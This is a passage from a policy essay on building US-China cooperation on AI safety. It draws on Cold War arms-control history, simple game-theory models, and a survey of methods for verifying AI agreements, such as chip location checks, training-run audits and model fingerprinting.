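GRIT differs from tit-for-tat, the strategy that won Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. Suppose Washington warns Beijing about a dangerous AI incident and later learns that Beijing kept quiet about one of its own. A tit-for-tat player would withhold the next warning. Under GRIT, Washington would send another small warning and explain publicly why, but offer nothing larger until Beijing responded.

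Lindskold, Walters and Koutsourais (1983), in *Cooperators, Competitors, and Response to GRIT*, compared the strategies in a laboratory. They had 87 people play thirty rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a simulated partner. In this game, each player gains by cheating, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do. The partner cooperated half the time for ten rounds, then followed GRIT, tit-for-tat or unconditional cooperation for the next ten. Both competitive and cooperative players responded cooperatively only to GRIT, but they did not have to answer to voters.

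Osgood's third and sixth rules are the hardest to follow in American politics. A surprise announcement gives members of Congress no chance to shape the policy, so they have little reason to defend it. A president who keeps making concessions when China hasn't reciprocated, perhaps during a spy scandal, is doing what opponents call weakness. The first rule is much easier to defend because it limits how far a president can go before China has done anything.

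### Kennedy's experiment

On June 10, 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy gave a speech on peace at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to reexamine their attitude toward the Soviet Union and announced talks in Moscow on a comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the speech. He also promised that the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other states did not.

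Five days later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, ordered a halt to the production of strategic bombers. Within ten days of the speech the two governments had agreed on a hotline. On August 5, eight weeks after the speech, they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests, but only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The Senate approved it in September. The Belfer Center's *Bold Initiatives to Reduce Tensions* (2013) also lists matching cuts in defense budgets, troops in Central Europe and the production of material for nuclear weapons.

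The sociologist Amitai Etzioni found in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that the episode had begun to stall by the autumn, because the administration thought public hopes were running too high, West Germany and other allies objected, and an election year was coming. Moscow had also started making its own offers. Washington had to answer them or take the blame for ending the thaw, and it risked losing control of the pace. Etzioni may have declared the experiment over too early, since the Belfer Center points to further initiatives under President Johnson. But Johnson had been Kennedy's vice president, so this was only a mild test of whether the approach could survive a change of government.

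Kennedy was probably not deliberately following Osgood. The Belfer Center says he knew the book, and Bidgood found it listed in Kennedy's papers, once as a gift. But his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, said he had not heard of GRIT until many years later, and that Kennedy had planned no initiatives beyond the speech.

Both countries also gave up little. The United States had finished its last series of atmospheric tests the previous November, and both countries went on testing underground. The New York Review of Books (1970) complained that talks on strategic arms, which did not open until 1969, should have begun in 1963, when the treaty was signed. The case is good evidence that small steps can improve relations quickly, but much weaker evidence that they lead to large ones.

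### Eight days in 1991

President George H.W. Bush went much further on September 27, 1991, when he announced nuclear cuts on television and challenged the Soviet Union to match them. Mikhail Gorbachev replied on television on October 5. The two sets of measures became known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026) lists what each side promised.

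| | Bush, September 27 | Gorbachev, October 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-range weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched ones | Eliminate artillery shells, tactical missile warheads and mines |
| Short-range weapons at sea | Remove them from surface ships and attack submarines | Do the same |
| Forces on alert | Stand down bombers and the missiles due for retirement under the START treaty | Stand down bombers and 503 missiles |
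| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missile programs and a short-range missile for bombers | Halt a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |
| Nuclear tests | No promise | Stop for one year |

The Americans acted at once. Koch (2012), in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992*, describes crews at eleven bases taxiing their bombers away from the alert areas. By the end of the day, for the first time in over thirty years, no American bomber was on alert. Bush announced more cuts on January 28, 1992, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia followed a day later. The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, according to Koch (2018), a shorter paper with the same title.

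Gorbachev's pause in testing also prompted members of both parties in Congress to propose a one-year American pause, which became law in October 1992. A rival's concession can give supporters of cooperation an argument that their own government could not give them.

But matching moves don't prove that one caused the other. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, Bush worried about who controlled Soviet nuclear weapons. He also wanted to save money, and the US Navy was already interested in removing nuclear cruise missiles from its surface ships. Bidgood and Revill report that he was ready to make the cuts even if Moscow did nothing. Sokov and Potter write in *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives 1991-92* that Moscow's reasons were similar to Washington's, and one Soviet official put the savings at 11 billion roubles.

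Some accounts also dispute who took the first step. Bush's measures took up proposals Gorbachev had made years earlier, according to the National Security Archive (2016). In *Following START*, Fuhrmann and Early give most weight to Bush's personal willingness to take risks. If they are right, another president in the same position might have waited.

Gorbachev had less success in 1985, when he stopped Soviet nuclear tests on August 6 and invited the United States to join him. The Reagan administration treated the offer as propaganda and continued testing. Gorbachev kept renewing the pause until early 1987. It probably helped revive talks on test limits, but it never became a joint ban.

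Bidgood and Revill conclude that a rival is more likely to reciprocate when both militaries are at a similar stage of modernization. In 1991 both superpowers had largely finished building up their forces. The United States and China are still building up their AI as fast as they can, so in this respect they look more like the superpowers in 1985.

### When a small step holds

A simple model from game theory shows why the size of a step matters. Suppose cooperation runs in rounds of, say, six months. A state that keeps its promises gains $c$ in each round. A state that cheats gains an extra $d$ once, and then the other side ends the deal for good. Later rounds count for less than the present one, by a discount factor $\delta$. The deal also has only a probability $p$ of surviving politics at home from one round to the next. Keeping the promise is then worth

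$$c + \delta p\,c + (\delta p)^2 c + \dots = \frac{c}{1 - \delta p}$$

while cheating now is worth $c + d$. Cooperation holds if the first amount is at least as large as the second, which means

$$\delta p \geq \frac{d}{c + d}$$

In an invented example, $c = 1$, $\delta = 0.95$ and $p = 0.9$, so $\delta p = 0.855$. If the United States makes one large transfer that China could exploit for a gain of $d = 9$, the threshold is 0.90 and cooperation fails, because China would get 10 by cheating and only about 6.9 by cooperating. If a smaller step reduces $d$ to 3, the threshold falls to 0.75 and cooperation holds, because China would get only 4 by cheating.

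Opposition in Washington also affects what Beijing does. If Chinese officials think the deal has only a 75 percent chance of surviving each round, $\delta p$ falls to about 0.71 and even the smaller step fails. If they expect the next president to cancel the deal, they have more reason to take what they can now. American critics who predict that China will cheat can therefore make cheating more likely by threatening to end the deal.

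The result depends on several assumptions. The gains are the same in every round, and both sides know them. Whether the deal survives at home is random and doesn't depend on how the rival behaves. Nobody knows which round will be the last. If one side cheats, the other finds out after one round and never cooperates again.

If cheating goes unnoticed for two rounds, the threshold applies to $(\delta p)^2$ instead of $\delta p$. The squared value is 0.73, so the step with $d = 3$ fails.

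The assumption about the last round is also doubtful for talks that depend heavily on one president. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports an experiment in which people played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots. Some players cooperated and then cheated, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon. A president's last year in office could likewise tempt officials on both sides to cheat.

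Cutting a transfer into pieces doesn't help if the benefit shrinks in proportion. Dividing the large transfer into three lowers $d$ from 9 to 3, but if $c$ also falls from 1 to one third, the threshold is still 0.90. Small steps work best when most of the benefit comes from the continuing relationship, as it does with a warning line, rather than from what one side hands over.

### What a government can take back

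Supporters of small steps often promise that the government can reverse them. Reversal can involve the law, practical arrangements or information, and a step that is easy to reverse in one respect may be impossible to reverse in another.

Legal reversibility is a government's freedom to end its commitment. The 1991 initiatives were very easy to reverse in this sense because they were political promises that neither side could enforce or verify, as Corin notes in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*. By contrast, a treaty usually requires notice before withdrawal.

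How reversible a step is in practice depends on the time and money needed to undo it. Bush could have put the bombers back on alert within days, but a dismantled warhead takes much longer to replace. The Pentagon's civilian officials insisted on keeping some cruise missile warheads in storage, according to Sokov and Potter, and the government did not decide to retire them until 2010. An AI company can close a foreign tester's account in minutes, but it would need longer to rebuild a security team it had disbanded because of an agreement.

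Informational reversibility is impossible because no government can make its rival forget what it has learned, even if it closes the channel, cancels the visits and withdraws access to its models.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal shows how much a carefully designed reversal can restore. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions. But a participant that accused Iran of a serious breach could trigger their return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not use their vetoes to protect Iran. This "snapback" also helped President Obama answer critics who said that Iran would take the money and cheat.

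Britain, France and Germany began the snapback process on August 28, 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. The Council's old arms embargo, asset freezes and ban on uranium enrichment applied again on paper. But Russia and China called the move invalid, so snapback did not restore the great-power agreement that had made the sanctions effective. It also could not undo what Iranian engineers had learned since 2015 by building and running better centrifuges. By June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade.

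The mechanism didn't protect the deal from American politics either. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018. When his administration tried to trigger snapback in 2020, most of the Council refused to recognize the attempt because the United States had already left.

Under an AI agreement, access and visits could lapse automatically unless each government confirmed every six months that the other had kept its promises. At home, officials should promise only that this can stop further transfers, because it can't undo past ones.

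### A ladder for AI

A cautious government would start with alerts, add shared tests, and consider joint research only after both had worked.

Sharing alerts is almost fully reversible in law and in practice, though neither government can take back what past alerts revealed. The two sides could begin with trial messages, then report minor incidents, and then serious ones. A good condition for moving on to tests would be that each government has reported at least one incident it would have preferred to hide, because only such a report shows that a government is willing to use the line, whereas trial messages just show that it works.

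Shared tests are harder to take back, because developers can train on the questions. The two sides can limit the loss by exchanging one test at a time, starting with tests they expect to replace soon. The exchange of testing practices that Bessent described in November would be a first move of this kind, and it would come before the alert channel has any public record of use.

Joint research can be reversed only in law and in some practical ways, so officials have to treat whatever their country shares each month as permanently transferred.

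The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler pointed out, and Bidgood repeats in her article, that GRIT cannot ensure that a partner who was honest when little was at stake will stay honest when the stakes rise. To see the same difficulty in the formula, suppose the gain from cheating is 1 for alerts, 3 for shared tests and 9 for joint research, with the other numbers as before. The thresholds are then 0.50, 0.75 and 0.90, so at 0.855 alerts and tests hold but joint research fails. Joint research would need about a 95 percent chance of surviving politics at home in each round. Success with the earlier steps might not raise the chance that far, so it may be sensible to stop well short of the top of the ladder.

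### Acting in parallel

In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Matt Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment proposes "AI safety in parallel", the idea MacCarthy and Schonander borrowed. Neither country's safety work would depend on the other's, which would avoid much of the problem. Because each country would act for its own security, Sheehan expects the most important decisions to come from within the two countries, and he would treat a binding agreement as a bonus.

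Talks would still let each side learn better methods and see whether the other understands the danger. Americans who doubt a Chinese official's claim that Beijing takes a risk seriously can often tell, after some hours of technical discussion, whether the official's colleagues have thought about the problem. Without such contact, Sheehan warns, leaders in each country will assume that the other is ignoring safety in order to win.

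In the model, a state gains nothing by cheating on a measure it wants anyway, so $d$ is zero and cooperation doesn't depend on how long the deal lasts. Parallel action is also easier to defend at home, because a senator can't complain that China gave nothing in return for something America did for its own benefit.

This only works for measures that benefit a country even if its rival doesn't take them. If an American company delays a powerful model while Chinese companies keep releasing theirs, it may lose customers and part of its lead. Roytburg reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the Security Council in September that his company had slowed its development before and would do so again. Other companies may be less willing, and a long delay across the whole industry would probably need some assurance that China would slow down too. Sheehan accepts that his approach may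 not be enough.

Exchanging methods also carries risk. Sheehan suggests that the United States should want even an adversary to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. That seems right, but critics will argue about the 2 percent capability gain, which is as hard to estimate beforehand as any other spillover.

Amodei proposed a more ambitious sequence to the Security Council on September 23. He would begin with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and a global alert system would follow.

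Washington and Beijing have started at the other end, with an alert channel and no means of verification. This order is easier for two rivals to defend. A single honest warning is useful even if the other side hides some of its accidents, whereas a ban that nobody can check is easy for critics to attack as soon as someone alleges a breach. Still, Amodei's first step would do governments very little political harm at home, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids them to make such weapons. His second step matters more, since larger promises would be hard to defend without it.

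### Too slow, too easy to end

AI may advance too quickly for this step-by-step approach. If each of the three steps needs a one-year trial before the next begins, joint research, the third step, would start after two years. If the time horizon that METR measures doubles every three and a half months, it would grow more than a hundredfold by then, and the tests the two sides agreed on in the first year would be useless.

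The historical cases suggest that waiting takes more time than the steps themselves. Gorbachev answered Bush in eight days, and Kennedy had his treaty in eight weeks. Governments could run several small exchanges at once and review them every three months. But they would have less time to discover cheating before the next decision, and in the model, late discovery can quickly ruin a deal.

A step that a president can cancel with a phone call is also easy for opponents at home to stop, and some of them will have lasting reasons to try. In *Unilateral Initiatives* (1965), the sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz doubted that workers in arms factories would support measures that threatened their jobs, and he thought that competition with the Soviet Union had become too useful in American politics for leaders to give it up. AI companies that cite the race with China to argue against regulation have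 a similar interest in keeping the rivalry going.

Bidgood and Revill advise states that want a response to choose steps that require sacrifice and are hard to reverse, because such steps show that the offer is genuine. Osgood wanted each step to be small enough to withdraw without danger, yet large enough to convince the opponent. For AI, Washington could sacrifice something other than capability, for example by publishing detailed reports of accidents with American models. The reports would permanently embarrass the United States, but China would learn little from them about how to build a better model. Washington could also make the commitment slower to end by requiring ninety days' notice and a written reason, while keeping the power to stop a particular exchange at once.

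China might accept the early concessions and give nothing in return. The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for Moscow, and the international ban followed three years later. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly expanded its program. Critics make a similar charge about 1991. According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Nuclear Doctrines and Prospects for P5 Dialogue*, Russia broke its promises and built up shorter-range nuclear forces that the West cannot currently match.

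Osgood's first rule limits this loss, because a state that gets no answer doesn't make larger concessions, but the rule doesn't help it recover what it has already given. Nixon's advisers had concluded that biological weapons had little military value, and Bush had decided that his cuts were worth making unilaterally, so both presidents could defend their decisions even if Moscow cheated. An American president should choose the first steps with China in the same way, and offer only what the United States would not regret giving if China gave nothing in return.

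## Verifying before anything is handed over

Offers that the United States would not regret making are usually small. To exchange anything more valuable, a president needs some assurance beforehand that China will keep its side of the bargain. The simplest rule is that China receives nothing until it has shown that it is complying and inspectors have confirmed it.

### Why proof first is easier to defend

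Few members of Congress can judge whether a technical exchange with China is wise, but any of them can ask whether China passed an inspection first. If an undecided senator supports an exchange on that condition and it later goes wrong, the senator can point to the inspectors' report. If China fails the inspection, the United States has lost little, because it hasn't delivered anything yet.

An inspection should also change the mind of a reasonable doubter. Suppose a senator thinks there is a 40 percent chance that China is cheating. The inspectors catch a cheater 70 percent of the time and never accuse an honest partner. If China passes, the senator should lower the estimate to

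$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.3}{0.4 \times 0.3 + 0.6} \approx 0.17$$

A senator who started at 90 percent would still be at 73 percent. The rule can therefore win over undecided legislators without changing committed opponents' views much.

Verifying first can also cause a deadlock. The leading state has what the other side wants, so the weaker state has to accept inspection first and wait for its reward. American inspectors in Chinese data centers would learn how many chips China has, where it is short of them, and how well US export controls are working. If the talks then broke down, Washington would keep that knowledge and Beijing would have received nothing in return.

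*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman to AI. They think arms control is rare because the access that reassures a state about its rival also reveals weaknesses in the rival that the state could exploit in a war. Daley adds that domestic politics can make this worse. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The restrictions leave doubts about compliance, and opponents in the other country cite those doubts to demand more access.

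### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and the Truman administration had argued the previous year over whether to share atomic knowledge with the Soviet Union. Truman sent the financier Bernard Baruch, whom many senators trusted, to present an American plan to the United Nations.

The core of the Baruch Plan came from an earlier American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The report proposed that countries surrender nuclear technology to an international organization, which would control the raw materials and have a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear work (*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*). Baruch added punishments that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.

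Baruch's plan put control before disclosure. He told the UN that a country needed "more than words to reassure it" before giving up a winning weapon. Countries would first agree on the organization and the punishments. The organization would then survey uranium deposits and take over mines and plants, including those in the Soviet Union. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had, and hand over the rest of its knowledge only once this system was working. Baruch set no dates for these stages.

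Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Every country would ban nuclear weapons and destroy its stocks within three months, and the details of control would come later. Only the United States had any stocks to destroy. Each government was asking the other to give up its main protection first, which was secrecy for Moscow and the bomb for Washington.

Congress agreed with Baruch that safeguards should come before sharing. The Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, prohibited exchanges of information even on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could veto the plan in the Security Council, and it tested its own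 bomb in August 1949.

Changing the order of the steps might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had started a crash program to build a bomb in August 1945 and may never have intended to let inspectors in. Still, the episode shows that a proposal can be very safe at home because the rival is almost certain to refuse it. An American president who demanded full access to Chinese laboratories before sharing anything would probably be refused too.

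### North Korea's reactors

The Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on October 21, 1994, tried to avoid this deadlock by paying in installments. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had found signs that North Korea had produced more plutonium than it admitted. The agreement laid out a sequence:

1. North Korea would freeze its reactor and its plutonium plant at Yongbyon, stop building two larger reactors, and let inspectors watch the freeze. In return it would receive heavy fuel oil, rising to 500,000 tons a year.
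2. An international consortium would begin building two modern reactors of a type less suited to making bomb material, with a target date of 2003.
3. Before the key nuclear parts arrived, North Korea would have to let the IAEA establish how much plutonium it had made in the past.
4. North Korea would then send its used reactor fuel abroad and dismantle the old plants as the new reactors were completed.

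North Korea could therefore get oil and concrete by accepting a modest check, but it had to reveal its nuclear history to get the most important parts.

The deal met opposition in Washington almost at once. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans won control of both houses of Congress, and many of them thought President Clinton had rewarded blackmail. Clinton had not made the framework a treaty, so the Senate never voted on it and few senators had any stake in it. Congress funded the oil reluctantly and with conditions, and shipments often arrived late.

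In 1998 American intelligence suspected that North Korea was hiding a nuclear plant under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. An American team visited in May 1999 and found empty tunnels. The inspection removed one suspicion, but Congress didn't become much friendlier. Later that year it passed a law prohibiting exports of nuclear components to North Korea until the president certified, among other things, that the country was in full compliance with IAEA safeguards.

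Construction ran years behind schedule, and workers poured the first concrete for a reactor only in August 2002. Two months later, American officials said North Korea had admitted to a secret program to enrich uranium, a second route to a bomb. North Korea denied making the admission. The consortium suspended the oil shipments in November. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

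The rule served its purpose, because the key reactor parts never reached North Korea. The IAEA also monitored the plutonium freeze, which held for eight years. But the check that could have settled the argument was still years away, and until then the inspectors were at Yongbyon while the uranium program was elsewhere. Checks on declared sites reveal little about undeclared ones, which is also the main weakness of AI verification.

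The case also shows that delay by the leading side can do damage. North Korea could complain, with some justification, that the oil arrived late and the reactors were even further behind. Successful verification does not guarantee that a deal will survive politically, either. The United States abandoned the Iran nuclear deal while inspectors were still confirming that Iran complied.

### Measuring each other's bombs

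American and Soviet scientists avoided the question of who should go first by testing their verification methods on each other at the same time.

A dispute over inspections helped defeat a complete ban on nuclear tests in 1963. As Daley describes, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a technical expert. In 1974 the two countries signed a more modest agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate didn't approve it until 1990, but according to *The politics of verification*, both countries had observed it since 1977.

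The dispute was over how to measure the explosions. Seismologists estimate the yield $Y$ of a distant test, in kilotons, from the magnitude $m$ of the tremor it causes:

$$m = a + b \log_{10} Y$$

The constant $a$ depends on the rock. The rock at the Soviet site in Kazakhstan carried the waves more efficiently than the rock in Nevada, so a bomb of the same size produced a bigger signal in Kazakhstan. If $b$ is 0.75 and analysts set $a$ too low by 0.3, a legal Soviet test of 150 kilotons looks like a test of about 377 kilotons. The Reagan administration said Moscow was probably breaking the limit. In *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, Marsh and Evernden (1987) wrote that incorrect claims of cheating came from a failure to account for such differences.

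At the Washington summit of December 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to design a Joint Verification Experiment, according to an official statement in the Reagan Library (1988). The United States exploded a bomb in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and the Soviet Union exploded one in Kazakhstan in September. *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that each side had a team at the other's test with its own monitoring equipment.

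The Americans favored measuring explosions up close. Engineers lower a cable into a hole near the bomb, and the shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up. They calculate the explosion's power from how fast it shortens. The Soviets preferred seismic measurements taken from far away, but the methods could complement each other, since seismologists can also use a close measurement of one blast to learn how the local rock behaves.

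The Soviet technicians did not have free access to the test site. The Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that they lived in the government outpost of Mercury and commuted 35 miles to the test area. The United States conducted six other underground tests during their stay and kept them in Mercury for those.

Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed new verification rules on June 1, 1990. The Senate Intelligence Committee produced a classified report of more than 100 pages on ways of evading the limits and the risk of spying. The Senate approved the treaty 98 to 0, according to The Reagan Vision's *Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)*, and it was in force by the end of the year.

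Supporters and critics of arms control explain the ratification in similar ways. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment, while the Heritage Foundation's *The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty and U.S. Nuclear Disarmament* says concerns about verification lasted until the new rules allayed them. But the Berlin Wall had fallen by then, and both militaries already observed the limit, so accepting it changed little for them. *The politics of verification* also argues that people misused technical arguments in these negotiations to keep nuclear testing going. The experiment is therefore good evidence that joint measurement can settle a technical objection, but weaker evidence that it can persuade governments to accept limits they don't want.

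The Joint Verification Experiment's main advantage over the Baruch Plan was that both sides opened their test sites within weeks of each other and neither had to hand over a weapon or its design. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the most important result was the chance to get to know American nuclear physicists, according to *Lab-to-Lab* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

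### What inspectors could check about AI

No single instrument can measure whether a country is keeping a promise about AI. Researchers have proposed several partial checks, some of which inspectors could use now.

| Check | What inspectors observe | What a cheater could hide | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip location and counts | Serial numbers, or how quickly a chip answers a distant server | Chips in transit, smuggled chips, fake servers | Physical counts possible now; remote checks in development |
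| Data-center observation | Buildings, cooling equipment, electricity use | Small or disguised sites, and the work inside any site | In use for large sites |
| Records of training runs | Sealed records, parts of which an auditor repeats | Runs that nobody declared | Prototypes, mostly for commercial customers |
| Matching the tested model to the deployed one | A digital fingerprint, or answers to chosen questions | A second model for private use | Usable for models anyone can download; harder for closed ones |

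*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) rates on-site inspections as highly effective, but a recent indictment shows how a company might defeat them. It alleges that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China, and that non-working replicas with copied labels and serial numbers stood in for servers that had already left. Inspectors therefore need to switch machines on as well as count them. Another option is to pick a serial number at random and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to deliver that chip to an American embassy.

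Remote checks estimate a chip's location by timing its replies. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometers away. A secret key inside the chip proves which chip is replying. Owners can add delay to disguise a location, use unusually fast private lines to distort estimates based on ordinary traffic, or take over the server that does the timing. Nvidia is developing a version of this method. *5G CATS* (2026) calls such timing the state of the art and says that Nvidia's existing system for confirming a chip's identity doesn't show where the chip is.

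Location checks on AI chips have unusually strong political support in Washington. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously approved a bill requiring them for exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same tools could later monitor an international agreement. Beijing may view the tools less favorably, since it has already accused Nvidia of building backdoors into its chips. American tools would also not cover the chips that Huawei makes for the Chinese market, unless China declared them and let someone count them.

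Satellites can help find undeclared sites, but only large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the practical limit at about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100 chips (an Nvidia model that researchers use as a unit of computing power). A site of that size is a small building with cooling equipment that looks out of place on it. With 1,000 chips, the cooling units resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-meter container.

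Sales records fill some of the gap. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Research needs even less computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the technical innovations behind two leading models from Meta and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers had worked out about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. Nobody knows how to find every cluster of that size, so a ban on a line of research would be much harder to verify than an agreement about large training runs.

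An auditor can check a declared training run by repeating part of it. In *ReplayAudit* (2026), the company saves the model's state at intervals during training and seals the records with a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The auditor then picks some intervals at random, repeats the computation and compares the results. Because the auditor picks them after the records are sealed, the company can't tidy up only the parts it expects the auditor to see. *OVIG* (2026) uses a similar method.

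Random checks can limit cheating without covering everything. If a share $f$ of the records is false, the chance that $n$ random checks all pass is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

$$f \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

so 300 clean checks give 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the records are false. *If you can't trust then verify* uses this rule to explain a proposal by Naci Cankaya for auditing the answers that a data center sends out. The same essay concedes that training is harder to check than ordinary use, because thousands of chips exchange results constantly and an auditor may need the whole data center to repeat their work. In a site of 100,000 chips, even 1 percent is a project with 1,000 of them.

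The auditor also needs somewhere to repeat the run. Scher and Thiergart (2024) say in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that this requires a data center both countries trust not to leak their secrets, which they call "a tall order". *ReplayAudit* is about companies that pay someone else to adapt a model, and such customers are much less dangerous opponents than a state's intelligence service.

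The last check in the table is meant to catch a company that gives testers a safe model and then puts a different one into service. Commercial buyers already have this problem. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 paid services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not match the original weights. *DiFR* (2025) compares a service's answers with those of a trusted copy and can detect a heavily compressed version within about 300 tokens (words or word fragments) of output.

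This works well for models whose weights anyone can download, including most leading Chinese ones. American testers could check those without entering a Chinese building. The best American models are closed, so China would need something more. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to run the test inside a protected part of a computer and sign a statement that ties the result to the fingerprint of that exact model. But *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) warns that such a signature gives no protection if the company controls the whole signing system. A matching fingerprint also doesn't cover a stronger model that the company keeps for its own use.

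*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification. Three rely on chips or attached devices, which a determined state could probably defeat until engineers improve them. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These need less preparation and may reveal what the devices miss. Whistleblowing would be dangerous in China and awkward in the United States, where an engineer might have to report an American company to a body that included Chinese officials.

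The two countries could therefore start counting declared chips in large data centers fairly soon, but they could not yet show that no secret project exists. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* gives a more optimistic assessment of the next stage, finding that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort.

### How long cheating could stay hidden

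Even good checks take time to find a violation. Suppose that each month's checks have a probability of 0.2 of catching one, whatever happened in earlier months. The chance that it stays hidden for six months is

$$0.8^6 \approx 0.26$$

or about one in four. On average, discovery would take five months.

METR's estimate in November 2026 was that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. In six months they would grow by a factor of

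$$2^{6/3.6} \approx 3.2$$

A violator that kept up with that trend would have a one-in-four chance of still being undetected when its models could handle tasks about three times as long.

This is only a rough measure of the advantage. A model that can do software tasks three times as long does not make a country three times as strong. A hidden project would also probably have fewer chips than an open one and progress more slowly. If the agreement allowed the other country to keep improving its models, the violator's lead would be the difference between the two countries' progress, which might be small.

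The calculation may be too optimistic about the checks, however. A site that is well enough hidden to escape in January will probably escape in June too. Suppose half of all violations are of a kind that inspectors catch with probability 0.4 each month, and the other half are of a kind they can't detect at all. The chance of discovery in the first month is still 0.2, but the chance of remaining hidden for six months is now

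$$0.5 \times 0.6^6 + 0.5 \approx 0.52$$

Repeating the same inspection is therefore worth much less than adding a different kind.

Whether a delay matters depends on how long the other side has to respond. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Gan (2026), models a mutual pause in AI development, which is far more ambitious than anything Washington and Beijing have discussed. In the main example, the weaker country starts six months behind. If it secretly resumed work, it would need 12 months to catch up with the paused leader. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so after two years the weaker country would need less than six months.

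Cheating isn't worthwhile in this example if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent, because a country that is caught ends up in a race it likes less than the agreement. This requires a monthly chance of about 3 percent at the start and 6.5 percent after two years, so 20 percent a month is more than enough. But after about 19 months, the verification needed in the example costs more than the agreement is worth.

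Gan chose the payoffs for illustration, so 32 percent is not a real threshold. But the example shows why it may take much less verification to deter Beijing than to reassure Congress. At that level, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, which would be hard to explain to a Senate committee.

### Inspectors in American laboratories

Beijing would want the same inspection rights as Washington, so to check Chinese laboratories, the United States would probably have to admit Chinese or international inspectors to private companies in California. Those companies' most valuable secrets are their training methods, and some of their computers may also do military or intelligence work. A senator who supported verification in principle could easily campaign against the inspectors when they arrived. Verification, which was meant to protect the deal at home, would then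 give people a new reason to oppose it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for inspecting private industry by letting international inspectors visit chemical plants. When the U.S. Senate approved the treaty in 1997, senators required the government to obtain a warrant if an owner refused entry, and prohibited inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. The American chemical industry had supported the treaty, whereas AI companies disagree about international rules. The Biological Weapons Convention is a less encouraging case, since it has no standing inspection system, and Daley lists commercial confidentiality among the disputes that prevented one.

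The parallel action that MacCarthy and Schonander favor would avoid the problem, because neither country would have a promise to enforce. This is a strong argument against demanding inspections in return for a hotline or a testing method. It is weaker for measures that are dangerous to adopt alone.

Technical safeguards might also limit what inspectors learn. Cankaya's proposal keeps each country's electronics separate and passes data through optical splitters, which contain no electronics. The inspectors' computer could examine a sample of the work in a sealed room, but only a signed verdict would leave. Daley wants any such system to let the inspected side see exactly what the inspectors collected and kept, and says nobody has shown that this would hold up against a state. The idea has some support in China. Dong, in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University,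 calls for independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets.

### Verification as the first joint project

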